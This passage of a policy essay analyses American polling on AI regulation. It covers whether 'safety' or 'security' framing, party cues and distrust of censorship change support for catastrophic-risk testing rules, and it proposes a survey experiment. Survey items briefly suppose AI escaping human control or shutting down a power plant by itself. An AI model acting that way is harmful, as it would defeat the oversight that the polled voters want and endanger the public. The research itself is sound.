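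The study is good evidence that conservatives who complain about slanted chatbots aren't imagining the slant, since many Democrats noticed it too. It is weak evidence of speech control, because a model can pick up a slant from its training text without anyone deciding to restrict an opinion. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adds a little evidence of such control. Its automated test found that closed models gave markedly more culturally progressive answers than open-weight models. This could mean that companies' adjustments add to the slant, but closed and open models also differ in their makers and training data. Neither study connects the slant to rules about weapons or cyberattacks.

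A simple instruction may be part of the remedy. When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more, and perceived slant fell most among Republicans. Hall warned that neutrality is "not a panacea", since readers may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall also notes that the Trump administration's demand for AI free from ideological bias doesn't explain how to measure bias or how to avoid sliding into censorship. User surveys could supply a measure, but a government that enforced it would penalise some true answers because readers disliked them.

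People don't necessarily avoid an AI tool they consider slanted. In a survey of campaign professionals reported in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 74 percent of the Republicans named ChatGPT as the AI tool they used most. Campaign professionals presumably choose software mainly for its usefulness, and they can rewrite a slanted paragraph.

Refusals may cause more resentment, because they leave the user with nothing to rewrite. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbots' safeguards, found that outright refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions and partial help drew the least negative. A person who tells a pollster that safety measures are very important may still be annoyed when one blocks a request. Companies can reduce some of that annoyance without weakening a rule about weapons. For instance,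 a chatbot can explain how a vaccine works but leave out how to make the virus more dangerous.

### The contrast with social media

Research on social media gave reason to expect more conflict. Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the Americans in their experiment would remove harmful misinformation from social media, but Republicans were less willing than Democrats to do so. The same year, Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were less likely than Democrats to want it removed and more likely to call its removal censorship. Better fact-checking would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about whether anyone should remove false speech. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that concern for free speech also often predicts opposition to social media moderation, and contrast this with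 their own result for AI.

One likely reason for the difference is that the author of a deleted post can complain in public, and their followers may too, while usually only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. Another possible reason is that by March 2024 Republican leaders had been attacking social media moderation for years but had said much less about chatbots.

If timing is the reason, the difference may not last, because many people haven't made up their minds. In FIRE's 2025 poll, voters divided evenly over whether AI is fundamentally different from other forms of speech, and 42 percent agreed that AI helps people exercise their right to free speech. *Free Speech Online* (Goldberg, 2026) also found that fewer than half of Americans know the First Amendment doesn't apply to private social media companies. Those who did know were far less likely to want constitutional free-speech protections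 extended to social media. Someone who thinks Facebook can violate the Constitution by deleting a post could easily think an AI company can violate it when its chatbot refuses to write one.

Most Americans still supported restricting false information online in 2025, though support had fallen slightly since Pew Research Center's 2023 survey. Reason (2025) reported that 51 percent wanted the government to restrict it, down four points, and 60 percent wanted technology companies to do so, down five.

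The parties' views have changed more. Under President Biden, it was Republicans who distrusted government efforts against misinformation. In January 2026, a year into Trump's second term, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether they worried more about disinformation and fake news or about the federal government deciding what should be allowed. Democrats worried more about the government by 74 percent to 21, while Republicans worried more about disinformation by 58 percent to 38. By late April, a second Napolitan News Service survey found 52 percent of Republicans more worried about the government and 45 percent about disinformation. Each party's share of a 1,000-person sample is small, so the size of that shift is uncertain, but the Democrats' margin in January is too large to be explained by sampling error. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than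 the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

Distrust of official speech rules therefore seems to depend partly on who holds office. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed Americans under a Democratic president, before Trump's order against "woke" AI and well before Sacks called AI evaluators censors. Reading the same statement about "harmful content" now, a Democrat might think of Trump's officials and a Republican might think of Sacks's warning.

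## Do wording, party and trust change support for catastrophic-risk rules?

Most surveys about AI output asked about politics, offence and fake videos. A rule that makes companies test whether their models can help with biological weapons restricts much less lawful speech, so people who distrust official speech rules might still accept it. In several 2026 polls of Americans, majorities in both parties supported such rules, but the size of the majority and the gap between the parties varied a good deal with the question.

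### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, about a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary model review. The pollsters asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Voters chose between oversight and a lighter approach in five questions, and said whether they supported a single proposal in the other three. Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

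The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation, and only 8 percent preferred no regulation. But the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users, so neither option fit a voter who, like Sacks, wanted courts to hold companies liable instead. The choice between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models was closer to the dispute in Washington. On that question, 65 percent wanted required review and 22 percent wanted voluntary review.

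The standards voters preferred were fairly narrow. The institute described them as protections against extreme risks, such as bioweapons and AI that escapes human control. This is close to what people have in mind when they want to reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes, and it was popular with both parties.

The survey also allows a rough comparison between "safety" and "security". Among both Republicans and Democrats, 72 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release. National-security testing by the federal government had less support, at 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. If the wording made the difference, "national security" reduced support among Democrats without increasing it among Republicans.

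However, the two proposals differ by more than one word. One describes a requirement, while the other puts the federal government in charge of the tests, and some Democrats may have objected to Trump's officials running them. The sample included only about 339 Republicans, so a party gap of much less than ten points could be due to chance. Most of the survey's other party gaps were between two and six points, so they could also be due to chance.

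The AI Policy Institute is not a neutral pollster. Its release on an earlier poll, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quotes an AI Policy Network official who refers to "our polling" and calls for "AI legislation now". The June survey also used opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer questions online and sometimes answer carelessly. The institute gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but this doesn't make volunteers representative of everyone else.

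Other pollsters found similar levels of support. In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In May nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

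Support is less certain when the question mentions losing a race with China. A Politico poll in September found that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). Trump voters were especially likely to care about keeping the lead.

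Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid progress meant to keep the United States ahead of countries like China. As Fox described the choice, the careful option did not mention that the country might fall behind. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) did mention that risk, and a majority still chose stricter rules, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. A poll that leaves out a rule's drawbacks probably exaggerates how firmly people support it, but mentioning them doesn't always change the majority's answer.

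### How far apart the parties are

Two polls found 22-point gaps between Democrats and Republicans in attitudes to AI, although the AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible". *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found in June and July that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll in which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

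In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious. YouGov (2026) had found a gap of only five points on a similar question in late May. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of likely voters also from September, the parties mostly agreed on whether to put safety or innovation first.

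| Answer | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June | 72% | 72% |
| Want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | AI Policy Institute, June | 88% | 83% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late May | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% |
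| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% |

Party gaps are smallest on particular precautions and largest on how serious the danger is and whether the government has done enough. Someone may doubt that AI will escape human control and still see no harm in an off switch. A Republican who says the government has done too little is also criticising Trump's government, which supporting an off switch doesn't require. Opt-in panels can't fully explain the small gaps, because YouGov also uses one and found both a small gap and a large one.

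The partisan gap is much larger when a question names politicians, as in Annenberg's earlier survey from February and March. Respondents judged whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). That 65-point gap was still the smallest for any of the eight issues, and an unusually large share of people thought Harris would have done about the same. These answers suggest that AI could divide voters much more sharply if they came to associate its regulation with one party's leaders. They don't show that Republicans would reject a rule because Harris liked it, since judging two politicians is different from judging a policy.

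### How an AI rule becomes partisan

A *party cue* is a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters which side of an issue is theirs. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied AI policymaking before such cues existed for AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed four AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

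A 2019 Idaho bill concerned software that helps courts decide whether to release people before trial. Supporters first described the problem as racial bias, and opponents denied that the bias existed. Supporters then talked about the software's secrecy instead and dropped a requirement to show that it was free from bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The order was reversed in Illinois, where both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race, even though it had no means of enforcement.

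The debate over insurance in Colorado shows how the other two triggers can affect support. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified against a 2021 bill on discrimination by algorithms, while civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, a bill on facial recognition won more Republican support, including from people who had strongly opposed the insurance bill.

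None of these laws dealt with catastrophic risk, and only about 2 percent of the invited legislators took the survey. But the framework fits the dispute over embedded evaluators well, because Sacks's post contained all four triggers. He defined the problem as censorship, objected to putting outsiders inside private companies, and associated the evaluators with effective altruists and left-wing pressure groups. He also compared them with trust and safety teams, which linked AI testing to the argument over social media, where both parties had already taken sides.

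Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area where a proposal has the best chance. The Trump administration did something like this when it reviewed models as a matter of national security. Its example suggests that a rule about pathogens would do better as part of existing biosecurity policy than as part of a broad law on AI harms. This might not protect the rule for long, since opponents can try to move it to another policy area.

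### Whether leaders are more divided than voters

Republican and Democratic local officials became less divided over AI regulation after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. Some of the change may reflect differences in who responded to each survey. Still, Republican support rose while Biden was president, so these officials can't have been following a president of their own party.

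Officials from the two parties also had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. Jacobson and colleagues found the same pattern among state legislators. Similar shares of both parties would require companies to assess the risks of some AI products, but 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer methods, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

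National leaders seem further apart than voters. Trump rejected robust regulation in November, although 72 percent of Republicans in the June survey supported mandatory safety tests. He may have meant something broader than such tests, and no one has asked leaders and voters the same question. Some of the division is within his own party. Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies report *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). In the AI Policy Institute survey, only 20 percent of Republican voters wanted to bar states entirely.

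Republican voters may have begun to follow Trump in the autumn. In late May, 66 percent of them told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 54 percent gave the Associated Press and NORC a similar answer. The share of Democrats rose from 71 to 76 percent. Two pollsters with different panels and wording can easily produce differences of this size, so the apparent polarization may not be real. Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same question twice, and found that the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53 to 58 percent between winter and summer. That rise is small enough to be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the Republican decline between the other two polls.

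Timing also limits what the September polls can show. The Associated Press and NORC began interviewing people six days after Sacks called evaluators censors and ten days after Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. Probably few voters had heard of embedded evaluators by then. A third round of Annenberg's survey would provide better evidence of a lasting shift because it could show whether the same Republicans changed their answers after the midterm campaign.

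### Who delivers the warning

A warning can fail because people dislike the message or because they distrust the person giving it. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone tested the message alone by showing statements about AI without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against ordinary workers. Thirty-five percent agreed with Sacks's call to remove red tape. Thirty-two percent agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and almost as many disagreed.

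The Pope's statement was also the easiest to accept, since few people would want engineers to lack moral discernment. Because respondents didn't see the names, the test can't show how much the Pope's authority, or Sacks's position in Trump's circle, would have changed the answers. The researchers could have measured this by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

They did include party in a separate experiment. Each person read about one congressional candidate, whose party and position on AI the researchers chose at random. Trump voters became more favourable to Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. In the states Trump had won most heavily, Republican candidates lost support if they wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, although people are poor judges of what would change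 their own vote. The experiment shows that a Republican politician can favour some AI rules without offending Republican voters.

The same survey asked which harms should bring an AI company major fines. About 70 percent of voters supported such fines if a company's AI gave instructions to a terrorist or shut down a power plant by itself, and the same share supported them if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Support was 43 percent if a chatbot gave a student wrong answers. Voters evidently distinguish grave harms from trivial ones, but they don't reserve penalties for catastrophes, which gives some support to people who defend a broader meaning of "safety".

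Mentioning Trump may make a rule more popular with his supporters. In May, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 750 Republican voters about a plan for the government to test advanced AI for national security risks before release. The question said that Trump was considering the plan, and 77 percent supported it. A month later, the AI Policy Institute found that 65 percent of Republicans favoured national-security testing. The difference could be due to a party cue, but it could also come from the different samples and wording. To measure the effect of Trump's name, ARI would have needed to leave it out for half of its respondents.

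In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), an actual incident seems to have persuaded listeners more than warnings from famous people. Engagious, which tests political messages, played scripts to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and both groups found the danger much more plausible.

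Claude Mythos seems to have had a similar effect on the White House. But focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for a persuasive script. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

The July groups supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. So advocates may not need to persuade people that AI could end humanity before asking for incident reports or a way to shut a model down. Conservatives in both rounds responded better to specific measures like these than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy.

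### Doubts about competence and doubts about motives

People can distrust a regulator because they think it will do its job badly or because they think it will use its power for something else, such as censorship. Better staff and a record of good work could ease the first worry, but they would make the second worse, since a regulator that censors is more dangerous when it is competent. Published rules, a narrow legal remit and a right of appeal are better ways to address fears about motives.

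Polls mostly measure doubts about competence. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether people trusted the government to regulate AI "effectively", which suggests competence, and companies to develop and use it "responsibly", which is closer to motives. But some people asked about a regulator's ability are probably judging who runs it, as Democrats' growing scepticism under Trump suggests. FIRE's question about officials using AI laws to suppress criticism measures suspected motives better, though it concerned political content and not weapons.

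Neither party has a clear advantage in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle AI better. A bill that both parties sponsored might therefore reassure people more than one that either party passed alone.

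Trust in AI companies is also low. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. This helps explain why voters who doubt the government still want it involved. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose whether the government or companies should lead on safety standards, 62 percent picked the government and 24 percent picked the companies.

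When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whose advice on AI mattered most, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. But the two parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on particular questions, such as AI's ethical effects or its importance for national security. University scientists might therefore be more acceptable evaluators than people who have worked for AI companies or for funders linked to effective altruism, although the survey is several years old.

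Independent bodies appeal to people who trust neither officials nor companies, which may be why Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards. But the poll question did not name anyone who would set or check the standards, so someone could approve of independence in general and still reject METR after hearing Sacks describe its connections and sources of funding.

### What a conjoint experiment found

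Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder for people simply to agree with everything. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In their *conjoint experiment*, each person saw two imaginary sets of AI rules side by side, chose one, and rated both. A computer randomly varied three features of each proposal:

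1. Its aim was either innovation or safety.
2. Either the government or technology companies would be in charge.
3. The rules were either national or international.

A person might have to choose between safety rules run by companies and innovation rules run by the government. Nobody can tell from one such choice which feature decided it. But over thousands of choices, safety appears equally often with every other feature, so if people choose proposals with safety more often than those with innovation, safety itself must be the reason.

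People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Americans preferred safety and government control but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Before the conjoint, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference. Ideology also did not predict respondents' choices in the conjoint.

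This suggests that distrust of government won't defeat every AI rule, but the question about regulation didn't say who would regulate. A person who distrusts the government could agree that AI requires regulation and hope that somebody else will do it. On the four questions, trust may matter little for whether people accept the threat and the general idea of a measure, and much more for whether they accept a particular body and the limits on its power. The results also combine seven very different countries, so they could hide a pattern among Americans. The conjoint experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, where people may want government control for different reasons than they would for tests on pathogens.

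### How to test the censorship charge

These studies don't show whether calling AI rules censorship reduces support for them. The drawbacks listed in the AI Policy Institute report include slower innovation but not censorship, and its questions about safety and national security describe different proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the features of rules, and Toscano and Stone varied which politicians supported them. A direct test would keep the rule the same and change only what people hear about it.

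Suppose 6,000 Americans read that, before a company releases a highly capable model, outside testers must check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A computer would randomly vary the rest of the description:

- Half the people would read that this is "safety testing" and half that it is "security testing".
- A third would read no criticism. Another third would read that the tests will cost too much and delay useful products, and the remaining third that the testers will use them to censor opinions.
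- Half would read that the law forbids testers to consider a model's lawful political answers. The others would read nothing about limits.

Everyone would then answer the four questions separately. The criticism about cost is needed as a comparison because almost any objection lowers support for a proposal. If the accusation of censorship lowered support no more than the criticism about cost, it would have no special effect. If the accusation mainly reduced trust in the testers, and the legal limit restored much of that trust, lawmakers would have a good reason to write such a limit into the rule. If the word "security" raised support by itself, lawmakers might only need to rename the proposal.

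About 2,000 of the participants would probably be Republicans. Among them, a difference of about four points between the two names, or about five points between the two criticisms, would be too large to dismiss as chance. A second version could attribute the censorship charge to a well-known Republican, a well-known Democrat or nobody, to separate the effect of the argument from that of the party cue. The researchers should also question everyone again a few weeks later, because people may soon forget a criticism they read once in a survey but are less likely to forget one they hear from politicians every week.
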